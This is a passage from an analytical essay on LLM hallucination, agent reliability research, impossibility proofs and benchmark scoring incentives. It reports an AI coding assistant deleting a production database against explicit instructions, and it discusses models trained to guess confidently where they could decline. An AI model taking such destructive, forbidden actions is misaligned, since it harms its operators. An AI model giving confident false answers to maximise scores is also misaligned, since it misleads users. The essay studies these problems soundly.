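Marcus doesn't dispute that people are often wrong, but he argues in *Humans versus Machines* that their errors have different causes from those of models. People say false things for many reasons, including lying, misremembering, carelessness, drugs and mental illness. Model errors, he argues, come from predicting likely words, a process unlike any of these that also produces the models' true statements. He adds that even perfect training data would leave some errors, because the process that lets a model generalize also makes it hallucinate.

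Marcus's favorite example is ChatGPT's false claim that he had a pet chicken named Henrietta. He says he has never met a person who made up something like that except as a joke, and he regards it as a different kind of error from forgetting where he put his car keys.

Brain-damaged patients do sometimes make things up on this scale. *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (2023), an early blog post, describes people whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected and who invent elaborate explanations for what the other half of the body is doing. A commenter at Daily Nous compares models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that can cause severe confabulation, and argues that such deficits don't stop a person from being generally intelligent. That seems right, and these patients are perhaps the best human example in support of the reply. The example helps much less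 if AGI means outperforming people at most economically valuable work, because a patient with severe Korsakoff's syndrome may talk and reason well but usually can't hold a job.

Marcus's own explanation of Henrietta makes the contrast with healthy people less sharp than he suggests. An illustrator named Gary Oswalt worked on a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*, and Marcus suspects that the statistical reconstruction mixed up the two Garys. If so, a strong association produced a false claim, much as it leads people to misremember "sleep" as part of a list of words about beds and resting. The underlying mechanisms may still be quite different. Healthy people also seem to have some sense of whether they have grounds for saying a thing, so although I might wrongly recall a word from a list I heard a minute ago, I'm unlikely to claim that a stranger keeps chickens.

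Models produce true and false statements by the same process, but that doesn't distinguish them from people either. Hinton says human memory works this way, and Dean's testimony supports him. People differ in that they can also open a diary, ask a witness or refuse to answer. A language model on its own can't look anything up, though many current systems can search for sources and run tests. Marcus's claim that models never check what they say is now true of fewer of the products people use.

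Two critics of the Nature essay use the difference in process to object to its inference. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, argues that nobody has an alternative explanation for intelligent behavior in people, whereas the known mechanism of language models, statistical optimization of token prediction, is enough to explain theirs. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues more carefully, in the comments at Daily Nous, that an inference to the best explanation has to use all the available information, including how a system came about. A quick look is enough to identify fruit in a grocery store, but not if you know that people have been making convincing imitations and that you may be holding one.

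Vannacci's argument proves too much. Vannacci asks for evidence that a system's behavior goes beyond what its mechanism can explain, and no physical system could meet that standard, including a brain that neuroscientists fully understood. Token prediction also describes what developers trained the model to do, not what computations the training produced. Bergen, one of the essay's four authors, told Johnson that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Maudlin's argument is harder to answer. If it succeeds, human error and model error aren't equivalent evidence, because we already have strong independent grounds for thinking that the person who misremembers is intelligent. But it would show only that the model's good answers are weaker evidence of intelligence than a person's, not that the model lacks intelligence.

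Marcus separately objects that AGI should not aim to copy human faults. Nobody wants a machine that lies or suffers from psychiatric disorders, so the fact that people do is no excuse for the machine. He wants systems that reason and plan reliably about a wide range of things. This is hard to fault as advice to engineers, and we already expect calculators to be more accurate than accountants. But it is a view about what to build, and a machine that made human mistakes at human rates would still match people across most cognitive tasks, even if it were a disappointing product.

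### One task for people and models

*The Simulation of Judgment in LLMs* (Loru et al., PNAS, 2025) comes closest in this dispute to a direct comparison of people and models. It compares six models' ratings of the reliability of news outlets with ratings from two specialist services, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. It also reports an experiment in which models and non-expert volunteers followed the same procedure of selecting criteria, retrieving content from the outlet and justifying a rating.

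The models' ratings were broadly similar to people's, but their criteria consistently differed. The researchers also found political asymmetries in the models' ratings, and found that the models tended to judge a text's reliability by how it was written. They suggest that the models may rely on word associations and patterns from training where people consider the context.

This is better evidence of a difference in process than anecdotes about chickens, but it is still indirect. The study concerns judgments about sources, so it doesn't show whether people or models invent facts more often. The researchers could observe the criteria that models selected and the reasons they gave, but these may not be what determined the ratings. People, too, are often wrong about why they reached a judgment. A different way of judging also isn't necessarily worse. To show that the models' way is worse, one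 would want cases where their criteria mislead them and people's don't, such as a fluent, professional-looking site full of false stories.

### Noticing, predicting and learning from errors

How often someone makes errors may matter less than whether they can tell which of their answers are shaky. Someone who can tell can have those answers checked and work alone on the rest. A commenter at Daily Nous bets that a philosophy professor could say roughly where her answers to specific questions might have gaps, that these warnings would track her actual errors, and that a language model's errors would be completely unpredictable. This is only a bet, and the word-list experiments show that people can be sure of a false memory, so their warnings would miss some errors too. The news-source study, as Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe it, does give the bet some support.

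Part of the human advantage may be that people keep many of their errors to themselves. In the discussion at Astral Codex Ten, one reader compares reading a model's output to reading someone's thoughts before they have chosen their words, but allows that this applies less to models that reason before answering. During a conversation, people think of plenty of wrong names and dates that they never say aloud. A fair comparison would set a person's considered answer against that of a model with time to review its own. This would demand more of the person than most of the famous examples do, and would be easier on the model.

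Predictability depends partly on the observer. People have a lifetime of experience with human error, so they expect a witness to confuse dates or a tired doctor to skip a step, but they have had only a few years with language models. Some model errors are already broadly predictable, since models are more likely to get an obscure fact wrong if it appears once in the training text than they are a famous one. But a model can fail on an easy question just after answering a hard one, so its success on one task is a poor guide to what it can safely do next. We routinely assume that people who can do hard tasks can also do easier ones, for example when we trust a good tax lawyer to get dates right.

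The comparison favors people most clearly in learning, though they learn imperfectly. Warning people about the word-list illusion reduces it without eliminating it, and medical authors as a group have not become noticeably better at citing. Still, a junior colleague who is caught inventing a reference will normally remember it for years. Correcting a deployed model changes its answers within that conversation but leaves its weights unchanged, so the lesson is lost afterwards unless the surrounding software saves it or the developers use it in later training. That training can improve every copy at once, which no human teacher can do. For critics seeking a shortcoming that human fallibility doesn't excuse, the failure to learn lastingly from a single correction is a better candidate than hallucination itself.

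## The view that reliability is a separate and slower requirement

Some researchers accept most of the critics' evidence but conclude that the general ability of AI systems is real and rising. They see reliability as a separate property that improves more slowly and determines what work people can hand over. On this view, hallucination is one kind of unreliability among several. An agent, a model that uses tools as well as writing text, can also give different results on different days or fail when someone rewords an instruction, without inventing any facts.

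Few people dispute that AI models have become more capable. Epoch AI scored Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of June 2025 at 146 and its Gemini 3.1 Pro of February 2026 at 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The disagreement is about what such averages leave out.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks five times each, and both succeed in 60% of their attempts. The first completes the same six tasks every time and always fails the other four, while the second has a 60% chance of success on every task. A benchmark that reports average success ranks them as equal. But an employer could give the first agent the six tasks it can do and give people the rest, whereas someone has to check everything the second agent does.

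Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use much the same example and distinguish two ways of scoring repeated attempts. One counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the other only if all k do. The agent with fixed failures scores 60% either way. If the erratic agent's five attempts are independent, its two scores are

$$1 - 0.4^5 \approx 0.99 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.6^5 \approx 0.08$$

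The model completes 99% of the tasks within five tries, but only 8% of them dependably. The 99% figure is useful for judging its general capability, and the 8% figure for deciding whether to leave it unsupervised.

An agent that fails erratically is sometimes preferable to one that always fails at the same tasks. If a program can check the results, as with code that has good tests, the erratic agent can retry until it passes, and so completes more tasks. Retrying doesn't help when nobody can tell a good result from a bad one.

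### Measuring reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton group that includes Arvind Narayanan, developed twelve measures of reliability covering four dimensions. They took the dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as more than average performance.

Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. The group ran each task five times and compared the variation in success with the maximum possible at that level of accuracy. They also compared the types and order of the agent's actions, and the time and money it used, across runs. Robustness is how well an agent maintains its accuracy when conditions change, measured as accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The group injected tool failures with a probability of 20%, altered data formats, and reworded each instruction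 five ways.

Predictability is whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration compares those ratings with actual success rates. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that claims 70% confidence every time and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show which 30% of its work to check. A third measure, the Brier score, penalizes both poor calibration and poor discrimination. Of the twelve measures, discrimination is the most closely related to the complaint about hallucination, because a reader can't pick out an agent's false answers if it is equally confident in its true ones.

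Safety here means only how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how much harm results. The group reports it separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. In July 2025, for example, a coding assistant from Replit deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes.

The current version of the study tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want refunds or changes to their bookings. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26.

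### How far reliability rose

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. For nine agents listed on Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA*, a page of the study's public dashboard, accuracy ranges from 20.0% to 74.7%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.73 to 0.82.

These scores are easy to misread, because a high one doesn't mean that an agent is fit for work. The agent that succeeded on 20% of tasks has a reliability of 0.76. The group designed the measures so that accuracy alone would not raise them, and an agent that failed every task and reported zero confidence would score perfectly on both outcome consistency and calibration. This separates reliability from accuracy, but it also means that reliability starts high and has less room to rise.

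The table below shows what share of the remaining shortfall disappeared between one model and the next. The scores come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 48% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 | about 40% |
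| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.84 | 18% |
| Predictability | 0.69 | 0.84 | 49% |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 | 65% |

Counted this way, reliability nearly kept pace with accuracy, and consistency was the part that lagged. This comparison covers only one pair of models on 26 tasks, so it can't overturn the trend across all 15 models, but it does suggest that "reliability lags" is too coarse a summary. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 had a consistency of just 0.61, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model.

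The wider results are similarly uneven. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes their attempts differ more. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. On open-ended tasks, models have therefore become better at judging how often they fail, but not at identifying which attempts fail.

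Some of the apparent unreliability came from errors in the benchmark. Agents looked overconfident when they solved a task with confidence but were marked wrong because of a faulty answer key. Once the group removed the faulty tasks, predictability improved in almost every case. Consistency did not reliably improve, so bad marking doesn't explain the agents' inconsistency.

A more serious limitation is that the group used only one harness for each benchmark, and the choice of harness can greatly affect results. On *HAL*, a Princeton University leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on CORE-Bench when it ran inside Anthropic's Claude Code software. The leaderboard's team also corrected some grading errors and then declared the benchmark solved. Rabanser and colleagues plan to test such harnesses, but for now their results describe particular combinations of model and software.

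### The cost of each further nine

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led the AI work on Tesla's self-driving software, made the best-known argument for expecting slow progress. In October 2025, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called the work of making a system reliable a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine, 99% is the second, and 99.9% is the third. He said that every nine "is the same amount of work", as quoted by a reader in ctoth's discussion thread *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*. Tesla got through two or three nines in his roughly five years there.

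Put as a formula, if w is the work that one nine requires, the error rate after an amount of work W is

$$\varepsilon = 10^{-W/w}$$

This is steady exponential improvement, which would be impressive in most fields, but it feels slow because the visible gains shrink. Moving from 90% to 99% reliability removes nine failures in every hundred attempts, while moving from 99% to 99.9% takes just as long and removes fewer than one. At Tesla's pace, each nine takes 20 to 30 months, so an agent that works 90% of the time today would need three to five years to reach 99.9% and seven to ten to reach 99.999%.

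This calculation's weak point is that w measures work, not time. Tesla's pace reflects one company's effort on one problem, and an industry that puts in more effort each year will add nines faster. Kevin Kelly, on his blog The Technium, adds that extrapolation fails because each nine requires a new method or a reorganization of the old one. If he is right, future progress could be much faster or slower than the past pace suggests. Driving is also unusually demanding, because a car can't retry a turn after a collision, while an agent that drafts a contract can usually try again.

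Rabanser and colleagues make nearly the same assumption as Karpathy, and expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. They think the pattern of failures matters in high-stakes autonomous work until accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%, and they don't believe that agents built on language models are on track to reach that level.

### Hassabis on consistency

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, treats consistency as part of AGI itself. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he described current systems as "jagged intelligences" that can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still make mistakes in elementary maths "if you pose the question in a certain way" (Lokmat Times, 2026). NDTV reports that he listed consistency as one of three gaps, along with continual learning and long-term planning. After the release of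 GPT-5 in 2025, he had said that such simple mistakes "shouldn't be possible for a true AGI system", according to Analytics India Magazine.

Hassabis uses "consistency" to mean both even performance across different tasks and giving the same answer however a question is phrased. The Princeton group uses the term slightly differently, for how little results vary across repeated attempts at an identical task. His maths example is closer to the group's test of reworded instructions, where GPT-5.5 scored the maximum 1.0 on τ-bench, up from 0.87 for GPT-5.2. The fault he describes may therefore be easier to fix than variation between identical runs.

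Hassabis agrees with Marcus that a system this uneven is not AGI, but expects the unevenness to go away fairly soon. IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026) reports that he estimated at the summit that AGI was five to eight years away. A few weeks earlier in Davos, in a conversation transcribed by the World Economic Forum, he had kept to a 50% chance by the end of the decade. He also thought that coding and mathematics were easier to automate, partly because people can verify the output, and that one or two ingredients for AGI might still be missing. He therefore accepts reliability as a requirement for AGI without expecting a long wait, although five to eight years is outside the narrowest meaning of "near-term".

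### What the view grants the critics and what it denies them

The main concession is that deployment may lag well behind ability. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish tools that help a person, who reviews the output, from systems that act without human review. They argue that an agent with a 90% success rate can be good enough to assist someone, but not to work alone if nobody can predict which tasks it will get wrong. In *New Paper*, their account of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest this helps explain why agents have affected the economy only gradually despite doing well on benchmarks. Marcus makes much the same point about the effort of checking, but he also treats the errors as evidence about intelligence.

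Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, describes the barriers between progress in capability and its economic effects. It places reliability at the stage where companies turn models into products and applications, and human, social and organizational obstacles after that. An agent could therefore become reliable and still spread slowly, so slow adoption is weak evidence about what the underlying models can do.

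The view denies that unreliability shows a lack of general ability. An agent that finds the answer to a difficult, open-ended question in three out of five attempts evidently has some way of finding it, since long searches rarely succeed by luck. Its two failures show that it doesn't use that ability reliably.

Marcus and his co-authors would reply that the agent may only have learned to handle the original wording. If so, rewording the instructions should destroy most of its accuracy. In the study, six of eight agents kept at least 87% of their accuracy on GAIA, and the worst kept 70%. These losses are a real weakness, but they are smaller than one would expect if the ability depended entirely on the wording. However, the rewordings were fairly mild and kept the underlying task the same, so they don't show how the agents would handle unfamiliar problems.

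The denial also matters less under some definitions of AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous systems", so any delay in reliability would also delay AGI. Rabanser and his co-authors seem to accept this. They present reliability as one of six barriers to AGI identified in a report by the UK's AI Security Institute. Someone who holds their view can agree with the critics that AGI is some way off without accepting that hallucination reveals a missing kind of intelligence.

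### Whether reliability follows after a short delay

Optimists answer that reliability will follow capability. Rabanser and colleagues include this argument among the reasons they could be wrong. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so the distinction between accuracy and reliability disappears once accuracy is high enough. Reliability could also improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. If the trend in their data continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They reject that extrapolation because they expect each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, to be as hard to gain as the last.

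The step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 cut the error rate on τ-bench almost in half, which gives the optimists some support. Four or five more cuts of that size would raise accuracy from 79.5% to 99%, and about eight would raise it to 99.9%. Whether that is a short delay depends on how often such cuts happen and whether they stay that large. A benchmark of 26 tasks also can't confirm the later cuts, because detecting one failure in a thousand takes thousands of runs.

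A subtler version of the optimists' answer is that systems look unreliable because researchers keep testing them at the limit of their ability. As models improve, the tasks that used to be at the limit become routine. This fits the fact that the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are shorter than those it completes 50% of the time. But it doesn't fit Hassabis's example of a system that can solve olympiad problems but makes mistakes on elementary ones. The GAIA results are inconclusive. As tasks got harder, some models became less consistent, while others became more consistent, probably because they failed the hard tasks every time. Robustness had no clear relation to difficulty.

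The 2026 data best support a short delay for structured work. On τ-bench, which has a closed environment and a limited set of actions, reliability has risen along with capability. Reliability has improved only slightly on GAIA, where agents search the open web and a small misunderstanding can lead to an entirely different search. The study's newest models date from mid-2026, so it doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra. Rabanser and colleagues leave open whether general methods, such as reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of use, will improve every dimension together or whether each will need its own painstaking work. So far, calibration has improved a good deal without a matching improvement in consistency.

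## Why language models hallucinate and whether it can be eliminated

The critics' argument holds only if hallucination stays above a tolerable level for several more years. Since 2023, researchers have published several proofs that nobody can ever eliminate it. The proofs rest on very different assumptions, and the most general one implies nothing about how often a model errs, so it does not show that hallucination will stay above that level.

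### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, avoid defining truth in the real world by working in a formal one, where a ground truth is a function f that assigns exactly one correct output to every input string. A language model is also a function from strings to strings, and it must be computable, meaning that some program can produce its output in finite time. The model goes through a series of states as it trains on more examples of f. It hallucinates with respect to f if every one of those states gets at least one input wrong.

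The proof borrows Georg Cantor's argument that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. List all the states of all the models under consideration as ĥ₀, ĥ₁, ĥ₂ and so on, and list every possible input as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Now draw a table with a row for each state and a column for each input, and write in each cell what that state outputs for that input. The diagonal holds state 0's output for input 0, state 1's output for input 1, and so on. Define the ground truth to disagree with every entry on the diagonal:

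$$f(s_i) = \Delta(\hat{h}_i(s_i))$$

Δ is any rule that returns a different string from the one it receives. State 0 is then wrong about s₀, state 1 is wrong about s₁, and so on, so no row of the table matches f. If f(sᵢ) is instead defined to differ from the outputs of all the states from 0 to i, state k is wrong about every input from sₖ onward and so makes infinitely many errors.

The list can consist of a single model and its states, so the argument covers every computable model. A model that follows instructions to reason step by step or check its own work is still a computable function, so the argument covers it too. Xu and colleagues argue that the real world includes their formal world, so nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world either.

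That last step is much weaker than the proof, which constructs f specifically to contradict the models. If a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, f can make "Tuesday" the correct answer. The proof shows that every model gets some possible ground truth wrong, but it doesn't show that the model errs about the real world, let alone how often.

The proof does not depend on neural networks or text prediction either, so it also applies to chess programs, to the neurosymbolic systems that Marcus favors and, if the brain's workings are computable, to people. If failing this test ruled out general intelligence, no computer could have it, not even one that every critic would otherwise accept as AGI.

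Xu and colleagues also list tasks that are too long or too hard for real models, such as writing out every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 100, the list has about 10³⁰ entries, so no person or machine will ever finish it. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about breaking a cipher. Even a superhuman AI can't get around the limits of computation, but it can correctly reply that it doesn't know.

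Xu and colleagues acknowledge two exceptions to the theorem. A model that never answers a question outside its training data never hallucinates. The result for individual models also doesn't apply to a model that gets information about the ground truth from a source other than training examples, such as a database, a search engine or a calculator. They think such aids could work well but consider whether they can scale to real-world tasks an open problem. Many current products have at least one of these aids.

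*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the diagonal argument to models that spread probability over several answers. It illustrates the limit with a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. Any sentence the model produces is a wrong answer, and the paper also counts a refusal as a failure. People can't say a sentence they are incapable of saying either, and nobody considers them less intelligent for it.

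### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) offers a more informative result because it gives a rate. It relies on a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a naturalist records 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them belong to species recorded only once. Turing's method uses that share, 20%, as its estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species.

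Kalai and Vempala apply this to arbitrary facts, which no rule determines. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. If 20% of such statements in the training text report facts that appear there only once, about 20% of such statements in new text will report facts absent from the training text. A model that predicts text well must therefore assign about that much probability to statements it wasn't trained on. The training text doesn't show which of these are true, and far more plausible statements are false than true, so nearly all of that probability falls on falsehoods. When the model generates text, it produces falsehoods at about that rate.

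Their simplest version of the bound holds with a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{facts seen once}}{n} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} \;-\; \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when n is large and falsehoods greatly outnumber facts, so the bound is roughly the share of facts that appear once in the training data, minus any miscalibration.

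"Calibration" has an unusual meaning here, which is how well the model's probabilities match the frequency of statements in real text. A model that says "I don't know" about every obscure birthday is honest about its own knowledge, but it is badly calibrated in this sense if people who write about obscure birthdays usually give the date. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a model with an accurate sense of its own confidence must hallucinate, although the title could be read that way.

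The other assumptions make hallucination less likely: all the training text is true, each document contains at most one fact, nobody prompts the model with a misleading question, and no unseen fact is much more likely than the rest. Kalai and Vempala expect hallucination to be worse in practice. But they also say their result doesn't make it inevitable, because later training can reduce it by making the model somewhat less calibrated.

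The bound doesn't explain every kind of hallucination. There is no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes in arithmetic, since arithmetic follows rules. Nor is there one for it to invent references, since articles and books usually appear many times in the training text, in catalogs, on authors' websites and in other people's references. Invented references, which are among the most notorious hallucinations, must have another cause. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles alongside everything else.

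They add that even an ideal, "super-intelligent" model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text accurately. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats hallucination as a symptom of missing intelligence, because succeeding at the training task involves some invention, at least for a base model.

### From judging sentences to generating them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues extended this work to include prompts and "I don't know" responses and to cover errors of every kind. Their central idea is that generating true sentences is at least as hard as recognizing them, so the long-established theory of how classifiers fail can explain how generators fail.

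Imagine a quiz that asks whether each of a series of statements is valid. Half the statements are true ones from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. A base model can take the quiz without further training, by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Its error rate when generating text then satisfies

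$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{quiz}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing the quiz with what the model generates. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model accepts one only if it would generate that statement with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice the statement's share of the quiz. Rejecting true statements causes errors less directly. The model gives those statements too little probability, and if it is calibrated, the missing probability goes to other low-probability statements. Nearly all of those are false when false statements greatly outnumber true ones.

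δ compares real text with the model's own output, by taking the share of each that consists of statements above the probability cut-off. Standard training tends to keep this gap small. If there were a gap, raising or lowering all the probabilities above the cut-off by the same factor would improve the model's training score, so training would push in that direction.

For birthdays, the result can be worked out in numbers. Each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If N is the number of training examples, and 20% of them are birthdays that appear only once, the bound is

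$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 0.20 \;-\; \frac{2}{364} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

With a billion examples, the two middle terms are about half a percentage point each, so a perfectly calibrated base model gets at least 19% of birthdays wrong. With only 10,000 examples, the bound falls below zero and is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than 20%, so the figure is close to exact under their assumptions.

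That 20% is a share of mentions, not of people, and the error rate assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Users will see far fewer errors if most of them ask about Einstein, and far more if they mostly ask about their neighbors.

Some errors come instead from a model that is too simple for the task. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model can't correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because the last two words are the same and the pronoun is out of range, so it must be wrong at least half the time. Modern models don't have this problem. DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" seems to have a similar cause, since the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE". The reasoning model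 DeepSeek-R1 counts the letters reliably by spelling the word out.

Better models can therefore eliminate some hallucinations, while others will remain for as long as a model has to guess. In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues observe that spelling errors disappear with scale, but that no amount of pattern-learning reveals a pet's birthday. Critics are right that scale alone won't remove the problem, but the remaining errors concern facts that no intelligence could work out from the training text.

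Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". For example, a system that answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise responds "I don't know", never hallucinates. The difficulty is avoiding falsehoods without being that limited. Work they cite by Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) and Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

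### Why later training leaves the habit in place

Post-training can teach a model to decline questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that falsehoods persist because of how models are tested. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer earns one point, while an error and an "I don't know" both earn nothing. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this scoring. The tenth, WildBench, may give an "I don't know" a lower mark than a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

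They don't think that more hallucination tests would help much. Developers can use a single test to stop a model from starting too many replies with "Certainly", because the change costs nothing elsewhere. A model that stops guessing loses points on nearly every other benchmark. The proposed remedy is to change how the main benchmarks score answers, by telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and that a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. A correct answer still earns one point, and "I don't know" earns none. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

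$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. A model that is 60% sure should decline, since answering would give it 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points. At t = 0.9 the penalty rises to 9.

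Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that the SAT and several Indian entrance exams have used. The main change is to state the threshold in the question itself. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model does better under some penalties and a bold one under others, so neither is best overall. If every question states the threshold, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. Testers could also check whether a model becomes more careful as the threshold rises.

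The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Kalai and colleagues compare OpenAI's own results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. Right-or-wrong scoring puts o4-mini slightly ahead. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 3, o4-mini would score −201 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −56. Neither model was told about a penalty, so they might have answered differently on such a test. Still, a leaderboard that ranks o4-mini higher is plainly not measuring what most users want.

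Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing maximizes a right-or-wrong score, but not that benchmark scores are the main reason models guess, which is a claim about what developers optimize. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also identifies benchmarks as a cause, but adds that developers often train models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If that is the larger cause, changing the benchmarks would leave much of the problem in place. Search doesn't remove the incentive either, because a model whose search finds nothing useful still gains by guessing.

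Competition may also be an obstacle, because customers may not want a chatbot that declines half their questions and could leave for a rival whose model guesses. The 52% abstention rate on SimpleQA overstates the problem, though, because OpenAI chose those questions to be hard. A model can also give a partial or hedged answer. Someone who asks for a birthday might be happy with "some time in autumn", or with a likely date and a warning that it could be wrong. Doctors and lawyers presumably want a higher confidence threshold than people who are settling a bet.

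If the commercial objection is right, hallucination would persist for years, as the critics' premise 3 requires. But it would persist because customers reward confident guesses, so its persistence would tell us little about what the models are capable of.

### Internal signals of knowledge

The incentive account assumes that a model has some indication of when it is guessing. Marcus denies that a model has the means to check. The strongest form of his claim is that nothing inside a model distinguishes truth from falsehood.

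That form of the claim conflicts with considerable evidence. The base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated in the ordinary sense on multiple-choice questions, though reinforcement learning then made its calibration worse. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that detected hallucinations using only the model itself, by examining its internal state or token probabilities, or by asking it further questions. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which shows how asking again can work, since a model that had learned the date would have repeated it.

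Anthropic reported more direct evidence in March 2025, from a study of features in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. The researchers found that one set of features makes the model decline questions by default, and that other features, which respond to familiar names, suppress this default. The model answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines to answer questions about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model claimed that he played chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the features' activity changed whether the model hallucinated.

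The finding also supports part of Marcus's argument, because the features respond to whether a name is familiar, not whether a statement is true. The system can go wrong when a name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the particular fact. It also doesn't protect against popular misconceptions, since both the names and the claims in them are familiar.

Models that reason before answering may use such signals better. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined to answer more questions on its 2024 SimpleQA benchmark than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* suggests that they may have used their reasoning to recognize what they didn't know, but OpenAI could also have trained them to be more cautious. In the Princeton study, newer agents were generally no better at telling which of their attempts at open-ended tasks had failed.

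Models have some information about what they don't know, but it is incomplete, and their training doesn't always encourage them to use it. Better incentives can reduce hallucination only to the extent that models have this information.

### The open-world argument

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, agrees that hallucination is inevitable but rejects the diagonal argument for it on three grounds. First, the argument counts every error as a hallucination, including errors in a world designed to defeat the model. Second, it requires infinitely many inputs, whereas real inputs and outputs have a maximum length, so a large enough training set could in theory contain them all. Third, it allows only one correct answer to each question, so it must count "I don't know" as an error.

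His second objection is sound but of little practical use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens, far too many for anyone to collect all the answers. The objection to single correct answers is better because it removes an assumption the argument depended on.

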